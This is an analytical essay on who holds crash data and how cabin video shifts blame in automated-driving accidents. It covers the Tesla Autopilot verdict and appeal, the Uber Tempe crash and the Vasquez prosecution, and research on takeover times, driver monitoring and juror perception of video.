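Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* overstates the finding by saying that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations over the recovered crash data. That sanction came from Michael Robinson, a Florida state judge, in a separate lawsuit over a 2021 Model 3 crash near Coral Gables that killed Nicholas Garcia and Jazmin Alcala. According to CleanTechnica's *Florida Judge Sanctions Tesla For Discovery Violations In Wrongful Death Lawsuit*, Tesla's lawyers said they had handed over all the company's test reports in 2023, but in July 2025 Tesla produced another 123,000 pages of testing documents. Robinson found that Tesla had acted "willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" of his orders. He awarded the plaintiffs their fees and warned that further violations could bring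 much heavier penalties. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports that in 2026 a family, apparently in the same case, asked for sanctions that would end the lawsuit in its favour. The disputed documents covered design tests rather than crash recordings, so the case is better evidence of how Tesla conducts litigation than of what happens to a snapshot.

### The verdict and the appeal

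The Benavides trial lasted three weeks in the summer of 2025. The jury took less than a day to assign 67 percent of the fault to McGee, who had already settled, and 33 percent to Tesla. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. With $200 million in punitive damages, Tesla owed about $243 million. The verdict was the first by a federal jury over a fatal Autopilot crash.

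It is hard to tell how much the missing data contributed. The plaintiffs called three witnesses who testified only about that. Judge Bloom later ruled that Tesla's handling of data after the crash could not justify punitive damages, because it had not caused anyone's injuries. But Tesla complained in its motion that the jury had already heard all of it, and she still let the plaintiffs argue that it showed Tesla knew its product was defective. One of the plaintiffs' experts, Mary Cummings, told the press she thought the punitive award was a response to the cover-up. Nelson and his fellow panellist Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving safety, put more weight on Tesla's marketing, its weak driver monitoring and its failure to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads. They spoke within days of the verdict, before Koopman had read any transcripts.

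In a decision released on 20 February 2026, Judge Bloom upheld the verdict, saying the trial evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858), and several groups filed briefs supporting it that July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written with three other trade groups, argues that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that large awards will discourage companies from adding safety features. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, addresses only the punitive damages, asking the court to strike them out or at least cap them at the amount of Tesla's compensatory damages, about $43 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the whole judgment reversed or, failing that, the punitive damages capped at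 three times that amount, about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

If the plaintiffs had settled, little of this would be public. Angulo and Benavides Leon's sister say they turned down "a lot of money" in a confidential offer because they wanted people to know how Tesla had treated them. Other plaintiffs have settled. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Tesla's confidential settlement over a 2023 crash in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine in California, killing the driver. A confidential settlement can compensate a family but leave the crash data with the company.

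### The makers' reply

Tesla's main defence is that it made an honest mistake. Smith told The Washington Post that the company had been "clumsy" and blamed a "ridiculous perfect storm". Tesla says that it searched the places where a snapshot should have been, found none, and truthfully reported the result. It told the court that it had never come across such a failure and had no reason to try the untested recovery methods that the plaintiffs' consultant used. It also offered to pay the plaintiffs' expenses before the judge ordered it to.

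Large storage systems do lose track of files, and the volume of data makes this more likely. Each crash can produce video, radar readings and hundreds of other signals, and Tesla has many cars on the road. Volume can also be a reason to resist broad requests, because finding and explaining everything a car has ever recorded is expensive. Koopman says a memory card inside a Tesla's main computer can hold data going back to the day of purchase.

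But this defence does little to answer the case for outside custody, which doesn't require bad faith by anyone at Tesla. A victim who never sees the evidence is no better off if the company lost it innocently. If the company that designed the system could honestly search for a record of a fatal crash and miss it, then it shouldn't have held the only accessible copy.

Makers can also object that crash data exposes trade secrets. A snapshot shows what the software detected and what path it planned, which might help a competitor work out how the system performs. The concern is reasonable, but courts already deal with it in other product cases by letting the opponent's experts examine confidential material under an order not to disclose it. It justifies limits on who may see the data and how they may use it, but victims should still be able to find out whether the data exists.

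### Who else could hold it

The simplest remedy is a duty to hand over the data. Parties to a lawsuit already have this duty, but in Key Largo the formal request came four years after the crash and relied on Tesla to search its own records. It would be better for the duty to begin at the time of the crash. Tesla's servers already send the car a confirmation when a snapshot arrives. If the company had to send the same confirmation to the owner and the police, with the time and the file's name, Riso would have known in 2019 what to ask for, and Tesla could not have concluded years later that the car had sent nothing. This would cost very little and expose no trade secrets, because it discloses only that the file exists.

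German law requires a car's keeper to share handover data. To cover a full snapshot, the law would have to bind the maker too, because the keeper has no access to the snapshot.

Neutral custody would guard against a maker losing the record as well as refusing to release it. After an airliner crash, the NTSB takes the flight recorders and reads them in its own laboratory, so the airline and the aircraft maker don't control the evidence. A similar body could receive a copy of the snapshot after any crash that killed or seriously injured someone. It would need money, secure storage and rules about access, and it would hold sensitive footage of people who had never agreed to share it. The NTSB investigates only a small fraction of road deaths, so a regulator or an independent repository would have to handle most of the snapshots. Outside custody begins only when the data arrives, so a maker could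 still send an incomplete file undetected unless the record was built to reveal the omission.

Another option is to leave a copy with the owner, either by stopping the car from deleting its own snapshot or by letting the owner download it. Koopman advises Tesla owners to improvise this after a serious crash by letting nobody touch the computer and documenting everyone who handles the memory card, as a backup "in case Tesla mysteriously loses your data". But the owner may also have a stake in the dispute. A driver in McGee's position might prefer to lose a record of his hands off the wheel, and the people he hit would still have to get it from him. Still, two copies held by people with opposing interests are much safer than one, because whoever destroys one cannot be sure that the other will stay hidden.

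A copy is useful only to someone who can read it. Koopman says the data on the memory card is in a proprietary format that is "super painful" to extract, and even the NTSB needed Ford's help with BlueCruise. US rules already require manufacturers to ensure that a tool for retrieving data from event data recorders is commercially available. Extending that requirement to snapshots would let victims and their experts read the evidence without asking the company they are suing.

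## The case that recording the operator shifts blame to the operator

A record held by a neutral party can still leave out decisions that contributed to an accident. Lawyers who defend operators, and some scholars of accidents, worry less about who holds the evidence than about what companies choose to record. A cabin camera films the operator looking away, but no camera films the manager deciding that one person could do the work of two, or the engineer setting the software to wait a second before braking.

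People who hold this view can accept that the operator made a mistake, but they object that detailed evidence against one person, usually the one with the least power over the design, draws attention away from everyone else. Airline pilots have also objected to cameras in the cockpit.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest it can absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the system's reputation. The term "moral crumple zone" refers to the part of a car that collapses in a crash so that less of the force reaches the people inside. Elish applies it where people misattribute responsibility to someone who had only limited control, which she thinks can happen by accident or on purpose.

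She says this happens because automation spreads control among designers, managers and operators, while the rules about responsibility stay the same. US regulations have for decades made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, although software now does most of the flying. Regulators also treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot is left to blame.

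Elish's main aviation example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the computer stopped protecting the plane against a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down.

The cockpit design made this mistake harder to correct. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the plane's angle became extreme, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning resumed.

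French investigators cited the crew's errors, but also the frozen tubes, the cockpit's feedback and the pilots' training. American news coverage focused on the pilots. CNN waited until the second half of its story to mention that Airbus had known about the icing problem and was already replacing the tubes, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

Elish doesn't think every failure produces a scapegoat. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't have known, since the machine indicated that it had not delivered the dose. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of a widely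 publicised accident, and her cases suggest that it matters whether the operator appeared to have a chance to intervene. The Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, was widely publicised straight away, and the operator appeared to have had a chance to intervene.

### The Tempe crash

The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's self-driving division had fitted a Volvo XC90 with an experimental system that did all the driving on mapped routes. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a lit road outside a crosswalk.

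The car's data and the cabin video make it possible to set the system's actions beside the operator's:

| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her; system classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "other" and vehicle | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
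| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as "other"; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator steers | Turns the wheel |
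| 0 | Car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The changing labels mattered because the software discarded an object's tracking history each time it reclassified the object. It treated an object labelled "other" as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. For more than four seconds, it therefore had data showing a person walking steadily across the road but did not predict that she would enter the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although it trained its operators to watch for them.

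Uber added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The operator received no alert during that second. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

This choice probably mattered a great deal. Judging from its recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the system detected the emergency. It would have needed about 68 feet to stop at the braking force that police calculated for that car and road. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly.

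Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving. The companies said that the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and that the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system on. The car missed Herzberg in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research also found that a standard XC90 would avoid the pedestrian or slow down significantly.

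The evidence about Vasquez is just as detailed. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console 34 percent of the time. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during the previous lap. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash, but Vasquez had about one second.

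### What the cameras missed

The cabin video shows where Vasquez's eyes pointed but not what she was looking at. Before the trip she put a phone at the bottom of the centre console, outside the frame. Investigators found a slot there that could hold a phone in easy view of the driver, but they could not tell from the video whether she had used it. Streaming service records showed that her account played a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., and investigators inferred from the direction of her eyes that she was watching it.

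The road-facing video had a different weakness, because Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before the impact, starting with her shoes. After seeing the videos, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the San Francisco Chronicle that the collision would have been hard to avoid "in any kind of mode", human or automated, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows.

But the road was much brighter than it looked in the footage. NTSB investigators visited the site at the same time of night and found the streetlights lit Herzberg's path well enough for a driver to see her. In a police test, an officer driving at 5 mph spotted a colleague in dark clothing from 637 feet. That officer was going slowly and knew what to look for, so the figure is much too high for a normal driver. Still, the footage showed Herzberg for two seconds, in which the car covered only about 130 feet.

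This error could have helped Vasquez, because if nobody could have seen Herzberg in time, it made little difference where Vasquez was looking. But the early reading of the videos seems to have helped Uber more. Elish quotes Moir as also saying that Uber would probably not be at fault and that she would not rule out charges against the driver. By then television channels and websites were replaying both clips, and coverage had begun to focus on Vasquez as the cause.

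### Automation complacency

The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to monitor an automated system less carefully because it usually works. Researchers have found it among air traffic controllers, pilots and industrial operators. It tends to get worse as the system improves, since people who almost never see a failure become less likely to notice one. Vasquez had completed the route in automated mode 73 times, and Uber's test cars had travelled it about 50,000 times.

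Uber had also made her job harder. Until autumn 2017 it put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and another to take notes on how the system performed. It then gave both jobs to one person, saying that a new tablet had made the note-taking easier. An operator working alone had no one to help watch the road or remind them to pay attention, and had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

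Uber's supervisors could have made up for some of this by using the cabin video to check whether operators were watching the road, but they rarely reviewed it unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these reviews caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phone use. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. The company therefore knew that some operators used their phones, though the reviews were too irregular to establish how many.

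The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash. Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. If her earlier shifts resembled the one on 18 March, a supervisor could have discovered the problem by watching a few minutes of video. Instead, the system mostly produced evidence for use after something had gone wrong. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when a driver looked away for several seconds. These cameras could have protected both Vasquez and Herzberg.

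Complacency explains a wandering gaze better than it explains starting a television show and watching it, if that is what Vasquez did. The NTSB described her 26.5-second look as deliberate. In a separate statement, its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, attributed her behavior to having made the same trip 73 times successfully. Those trips help explain why the risk came to seem small to her, but she was still responsible for a task she had agreed to do and knew how to perform.

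### The prosecution of Rafaela Vasquez

Uber settled with Herzberg's family ten days after the crash, and prosecutors never charged the company. In August 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, which in Arizona requires a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation.

The prosecution used streaming records and the cabin video to argue that Vasquez had been watching *The Voice* on Hulu. A Tempe detective told the grand jury that he had seen her look towards her right knee at least 166 times, sometimes smiling or laughing. In *Demand For Dismissal*, her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison (2022), told prosecutors that the detective had confused two phones.

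Kratter and Morrison make the full argument in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, which asked the court to send the case back to a grand jury. The motion is advocacy, and some of it is unreliable. The lawyers write that Vasquez's conduct "barely cracked" the NTSB's top ten concerns, but they infer this from the order of the board's numbered findings, which is not a ranking. The board named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash.

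Their argument about the phones deserves more attention because it rests on physical details. Vasquez had a work phone in a black case and a personal phone in a shiny gold one. According to the lawyers, the video shows her putting the black phone by her right knee before the trip. Police found Hulu only on the gold phone. The video also shows her picking up the gold phone after the crash, apparently from the passenger seat, and call records confirm that she used it then.

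The lawyers conclude that she was listening to the show through the car's speakers, which they say Uber allowed. They say she was looking down at the work phone to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat app that Uber required operators to monitor. Listening to the show could also explain the smiles.

If the lawyers described the video correctly, it seriously weakens the claim that Vasquez was watching television. It gives less support to the claim that she was reading work messages. The motion cites no record of the messages, and the lawyers say they believe the police's extraction software could not detect them. The position of the gold phone after the crash doesn't prove where it was throughout the trip.

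Vasquez had also given the NTSB a different account, saying that her personal phone was in her purse, her work phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been using the tablet moments before the crash. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes.

Whether Vasquez was reading a message or watching a television show matters for blame, even though either would have taken her eyes off the road and put Herzberg in the same danger. If Uber required operators to check messages while supervising the car alone, distraction was part of the job, and it would be harder to call Vasquez's conduct a gross deviation from reasonable care. The lawyers say that Uber told operators they could look away for up to five seconds to carry out required tasks. Her final look away lasted about that long, though some of her earlier ones were longer.

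The lawyers also object to how the detective used the cabin video to estimate whether Vasquez could have stopped. They say he told the grand jury that he had used the slowest reaction time in the published range, 1.25 seconds, but that his conclusion depended on a time of half a second, which he took from Vasquez's eye movements just before the crash. With the slower time, his calculations had the car hitting Herzberg at 12 mph.

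If he did this, he gave the grand jury a misleading picture of the margin for error. But the calculation started with the driver noticing Herzberg from 143 feet away. The NTSB thought an attentive driver could have seen her from about 243 feet, which would have left enough room to stop even with the slower reaction time.

Kratter and Morrison blame the case against Vasquez partly on Uber's influence over the police. They say officers delegated much of the investigation to the company, and that the detective acknowledged speaking to its upper management but not to its engineers. An Uber employee had warned police in a recorded call that the company might not be fully forthcoming. The employee also accepted that the operator might share some of the blame.

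Some reliance on Uber was unavoidable, because only the company could easily interpret its own system. The NTSB also relied on Uber's data, but compared the speed and movement readings with data from Volvo's separate recorders. According to the lawyers, the grand jury heard nothing about the NTSB's findings, automation complacency or the removal of the second operator. Prosecutors said, in a reply quoted by Kratter and Morrison, that Vasquez could present her "alternative account" at trial and that they did not have to give the grand jury every theory that might help her.

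In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Because there was no trial, no jury decided which phone she had been looking at or how much of the blame belonged to Uber.

### The recording or its reader

The NTSB used the same cabin video as the police and held the company responsible as well as the operator. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing causes, and traced all of them to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety plan or safety department, and had assigned the safety manager's duties to its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management. The board also cited Arizona's lax oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

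The board could reach these conclusions because, besides having the video, it interviewed supervisors, examined staffing decisions and obtained Uber's account of how the braking worked. It was also trying to prevent another crash, so it had to ask why an operator would look away so often without anyone noticing. The grand jury, by contrast, had to decide whether there was enough evidence to charge one person. Much of the blame shifted because of what investigators asked and whom they asked, which is a reason to doubt that the recording itself caused the shift.

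Elish's supporters could reply that even the NTSB named Vasquez's failure as the probable cause and listed Uber's failures as contributing factors. That ordering is open to question, since Uber chose to rely on a single human monitor despite decades of research on how badly people do that job. But the NTSB does not assign legal fault. Vasquez, who needed to look at the road and press the brake, also had more control than the Air France pilots in Elish's main example, who faced confusing instruments and contradictory warnings.

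The recordings did favour Uber in another way, because of the order in which the evidence came out. Within days, the public saw a clip of the driver looking at her lap, which anyone can understand. The software had also kept discarding its record of where Herzberg had been, but that takes several sentences to explain, and the NTSB didn't publish the full sequence until twenty months later. Experiments on how people assign blame can test whether such a clip changes their judgment.

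Removing the camera would not have kept blame from shifting to the operator. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, one of Elish's other examples, there was no video of the operators, yet a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline less than two weeks later. The plant's management was one of the main sources for that coverage, and the control room's poor design got much less attention. Without the cabin video in Tempe, police would still have had the streaming records, but Vasquez would have lost her best evidence about the phones.

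Records of an operator's lapses can also count against the maker, as the driver's Autopilot penalties did in the Key Largo case. The unwatched cabin video similarly counted against Uber in the NTSB's report. In both cases, the evidence against the company depended on showing what it knew, or could easily have found out, before the crash.

A company that films its operators should therefore have to record its own supervision, including who reviewed the footage, when, and what they did about it. Uber kept records only of the checks that found a violation, so it could not tell investigators how often it had checked.

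## What video of an operator proves

The cabin video from Tempe shows Rafaela Vasquez looking down just before the crash, and viewers can easily conclude from such footage that the operator caused the harm.

That conclusion may be right. But to reach it from a video of someone's face, an investigator has to establish five things:

1. The operator's eyes were off the road. Video can show this if the camera has a clear view of the eyes and its clock matches the car's.
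2. The operator was not paying attention to the driving. A person who looks away may be checking a mirror, so the investigator also needs footage of the road and a list of the tasks the operator had to do.
3. The operator was unaware of the hazard. Someone can notice a hazard before looking away, or stare at it without recognising the danger. The operator's own account, the first movement of the pedals or wheel, and any warnings from the system all help here.
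4. The operator had time to act. This depends on when the hazard became visible, which calls for road footage or measurements at the scene, and on how long people take to respond.
5. Acting would have made a difference. The investigator needs the car's speed, its distance from the hazard and its braking force, and has to know whether the system would have obeyed the operator.

### Four seconds to avoid a truck

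Suppose a car on driver assistance is travelling at 40 mph towards a stopped truck that the system has missed. The truck becomes visible four seconds before impact. The operator is looking at a phone and looks up one second after the truck appears. The operator needs two to three seconds to take over, from seeing the truck to braking hard.

If braking starts with *t* seconds left, a car at speed *v* has a distance of *vt* in which to stop. With a braking force of *a*, it hits the truck at a speed of √(*v*² − 2*avt*), or stops in time if the figure under the root is zero or less. Hard braking on a dry road is about 7 metres per second squared, which gives these results:

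| Operator | Takeover needs 2 seconds | Takeover needs 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the road throughout | Stops about 42 feet short | Hits the truck at 19 mph |
| Looks up after 1 second | Hits the truck at 19 mph | Hits the truck at 40 mph |

The cabin video could look the same whether an operator needs two seconds to take over or three. If two seconds are enough, looking at the phone turned a near miss into a collision. If it takes three, an attentive operator would also have hit the truck, though at less than half the speed.

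The result also depends on how long the truck was visible. If it had come into view only two seconds before impact, even an attentive operator would have hit it at full speed, and the phone would have made no difference. If it had been visible for eight seconds, an operator who looked up after one second would have had plenty of time to stop, so something other than that first glance away would have to explain the crash. A prosecutor who proves only that the operator was on the phone hasn't shown what an attentive person could have done differently.

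### How long people take to take over

Two to three seconds is close to the average that researchers have measured. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles on takeovers, cites an average of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases in earlier research, counted from the system's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. But the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and a minority of drivers take much longer than the average. In a separate set of 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, the average was only 1.14 seconds, so an expert witness for either side can find a published figure that supports their case.

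Traffic can slow a driver more than distraction does. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation in light traffic added less than 0.2 seconds. Talking leaves the eyes free, so this doesn't show that reading a message is harmless. But an attentive driver in heavy traffic could easily use most of a four-second window.

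These averages also fit Level 2 cars poorly, since those cars may never ask the driver to take over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. In 65.6 percent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off. An investigator who treats the switch-off as the moment the driver responded will therefore often place the response too late.

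The danger also tends to keep growing after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. They measured time to collision, the seconds left before impact if both vehicles kept their speeds. In 78.5 percent of cases, its minimum was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, it reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. The table above therefore favors the operator, because it assumes full braking from the first instant.

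### Watching the road without seeing the danger

Footage of an operator with eyes on the road can mislead in the operator's favour. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a car that drove itself very reliably. After half an hour, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers still crashed while looking at the object. They would have looked attentive on a cabin video, but they seem to have expected the car to deal with the object.

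*EyeCue* (2026) tries to detect cognitive distraction, in which a driver's mind is elsewhere, by combining eye tracking with video of what the driver sees. In one test it identified 167 of 242 clips of distracted drivers and classed the other 75 as attentive. A method that misses almost a third of these clips may be useful for triggering a warning, but its classification of a particular driver as attentive is weak evidence that the driver was concentrating.

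### How accurate driver monitoring is

Lawyers and fleet managers may see only a log of alerts from software that analysed the cabin video. The software usually measures gaze, and the word "distracted" in the log is an interpretation. *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025), a review for a British government agency, explains that the European Union's rule on distraction warnings depends on how long the driver looks at a defined area. The rule sets no numerical limit on false alerts.

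According to Deans and colleagues, the 2026 protocol from Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, recommends that driver-monitoring systems detect at least 80 percent of long distractions and 60 percent of phone use. It also recommends no more than one false distraction alert in 20 hours of driving.

Even at that standard, the reliability of an alert depends on how often the driver is distracted. A system might detect 80 percent of long distractions and give one false alert every 20 hours. A careful driver with one real lapse in that time would produce 0.8 correct alerts on average and one false alert, so more than half of the alerts would be wrong. A driver with ten lapses in the same period would produce eight correct alerts for each false one. A single alert is therefore weak evidence against someone with a clean record, but a long run of alerts is unlikely to be entirely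 false. If the system misses 40 percent of phone use, the absence of an alert is weak evidence that the driver was not using a phone.

Driver monitoring systems in cars already on sale vary widely in accuracy. For What Car?'s *Driver monitoring systems 2025* (2025), testers drove six new models around a 10-mile loop, first paying full attention and then deliberately looking away. The Mazda CX-80 gave no false alerts and generally warned drivers after they had looked away for about three seconds. The Leapmotor C10 gave three false alerts, including one while the driver was looking at the road ahead, and gave no alert when the driver looked down into their lap for three seconds. The Lexus LBX gave repeated warnings unless the driver raised the seat so that the camera could see their eyes. The test was small, but it shows why an alert is weak evidence unless the make of car is known and someone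 has checked the original video. Euro NCAP now also evaluates each car on the road, and its *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) allows it to withhold a score if drivers are likely to find the system seriously unacceptable.

Drivers who dispute an alert can be wrong too. In *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, a survey of US owners, some reported false alerts, but misunderstandings about what should trigger an alert appeared to have distorted their impressions.

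Experimental systems have a similar difficulty with attentive drivers. The prototype in *Driver Monitoring System Using Computer Vision for Real-Time Detection of Fatigue, Distraction* detected every staged glance by 27 people but recognised normal, forward-facing driving in only 20 of them. Dontoh, Ivey and Aboah (2025), in *A Contextual Analysis of Driver-Facing and Dual-View Video Inputs for Distraction Detection*, tested three video models on recordings of everyday driving. The best sorted five-second clips into six categories with 55.3 percent accuracy. That figure understates how well software can detect a long look away, because the categories included behaviour as subtle as listening to the radio. But the researchers also warn that software given only driver-facing video can mistake a mirror check for distraction, and the people who labelled their clips watched both the driver and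 the road. Adding the road view improved one model by 9.8 percentage points but worsened another by 7.2, so extra footage helps only if the software can use it.

### How viewers judge a video

A court can avoid the software's errors by watching the video itself, but playback speed and camera angle can change what people see in it.

*Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent* (Converse, Caruso and Burns, 2016) reports four experiments with 1,610 people, using surveillance footage of a murder and replays of violent contact in American football. Viewers who saw an action in slow motion judged it more intentional, partly because they felt the person had more time to act. In one experiment, reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *Can slow-motion video bias jury trials?*, mock juries who saw a fatal shooting in slow motion were nearly four times as likely to unanimously find first-degree murder.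 *Slow motion increases perceived intent* (Bownds, 2016) reproduces the summary of four more experiments, with 2,737 people, in which showing the video at both normal speed and in slow motion reduced the bias but did not remove it.

Slow-motion video makes juries more likely to convict, and telling viewers the true duration did not remove the effect, according to Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* found that slow motion also led referees to choose harsher penalties for high-impact tackles. None of these clips showed someone supervising a machine, but a slowed-down second of an operator looking up could plausibly seem like ample time to brake. This matters even when nobody accuses the operator of meaning harm, because disputes over cabin video often depend on whether the operator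 had time to respond.

Camera angle has a comparable effect. Turner, Caruso and colleagues (2019), in *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera*, compared footage of the same incidents from a camera worn by the person acting and one filming that person from outside. In their first experiment, 250 people watched real police incidents and rated the officers' actions as less intentional in body camera footage (5.10) than in dashboard footage (5.61). In a later experiment, the difference disappeared when the wearer's arms or feet were visible in the body camera clip, so viewers seem to attribute more intent to a person they can see. A cabin camera shows the operator prominently but cannot show the software, so its footage may lead viewers to attribute more intent to the operator.

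But video does not always increase blame. In the last experiment, 203 people eligible for jury service in Illinois read a police report about an officer who startled a driver, causing a crash. About 73 percent of those who only read the report would have indicted the officer for assault, compared with 70.6 percent of those who also saw dashboard footage and 48.6 percent of those who also saw body camera footage. Yet the people who only read the report rated the officer's act as the least intentional, which Turner and colleagues had not expected and could not fully explain.

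Viewers can also disagree about an unedited clip. In Scott v. Harris, the US Supreme Court relied on video of a police chase to conclude that no reasonable juror could doubt that the fleeing driver was dangerous enough to justify ramming his car. Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009), in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, showed the video to about 1,350 Americans. Most agreed with the Court, but their judgments of the risk varied sharply with their cultural outlook. The researchers thought the ruling might be defensible but objected to the Court's claim that only one view of the facts was reasonable. Jurors' attitudes to technology companies might similarly divide them over a cabin video.

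### Blame when both the person and the machine fail

People tend to blame the human more even without a video. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked people in the United States to read about cars that had killed a pedestrian and to rate blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100. In one version of the first study, which had 786 participants, a car drove itself while a person supervised, and both failed to avoid the pedestrian. The person scored 73 and the car 57. When a second machine supervised instead and made the same mistake, the driving machine scored 68, so sharing the mistake with a human seems to have reduced the blame it received.

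When only one of the two had made a mistake, participants blamed an erring machine about as much as an erring person, so they were not lenient towards machines in general. The difference in blame also disappeared in a third study, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. The finding applies best to cases such as Tempe, where the operator and the system both missed a chance to prevent the harm.

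*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people consider a driver's ability to respond when assigning blame. Each of the 250 participants received one of five descriptions of a car that suddenly asked its driver to take over. The driver was attentive, distracted by the entertainment screen for a short or long time, or daydreaming for a short or long time. In every version the driver failed to take over and the car crashed.

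Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less able to avoid the crash, but this had no detectable effect on how responsible participants held the drivers. Distraction raised the driver's responsibility rating by about 10 points out of 100, much less than the gap of about 56 points between driver and manufacturer. Participants could reasonably have held drivers who chose to read the news responsible for being unprepared, but that doesn't explain why they blamed daydreamers just as much, or why attentive drivers also received most of the blame. Many seem to have inferred the driver's fault from the driver's duty without considering what the driver could have done in the time available.

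A record of what the AI detected can make the human look worse. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. When an AI had flagged the abnormality, 72.9 percent found against the radiologist, according to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, an article by AZmed, which sells such software. When the AI had also missed the brain bleed, half did. The share fell to a third when participants learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

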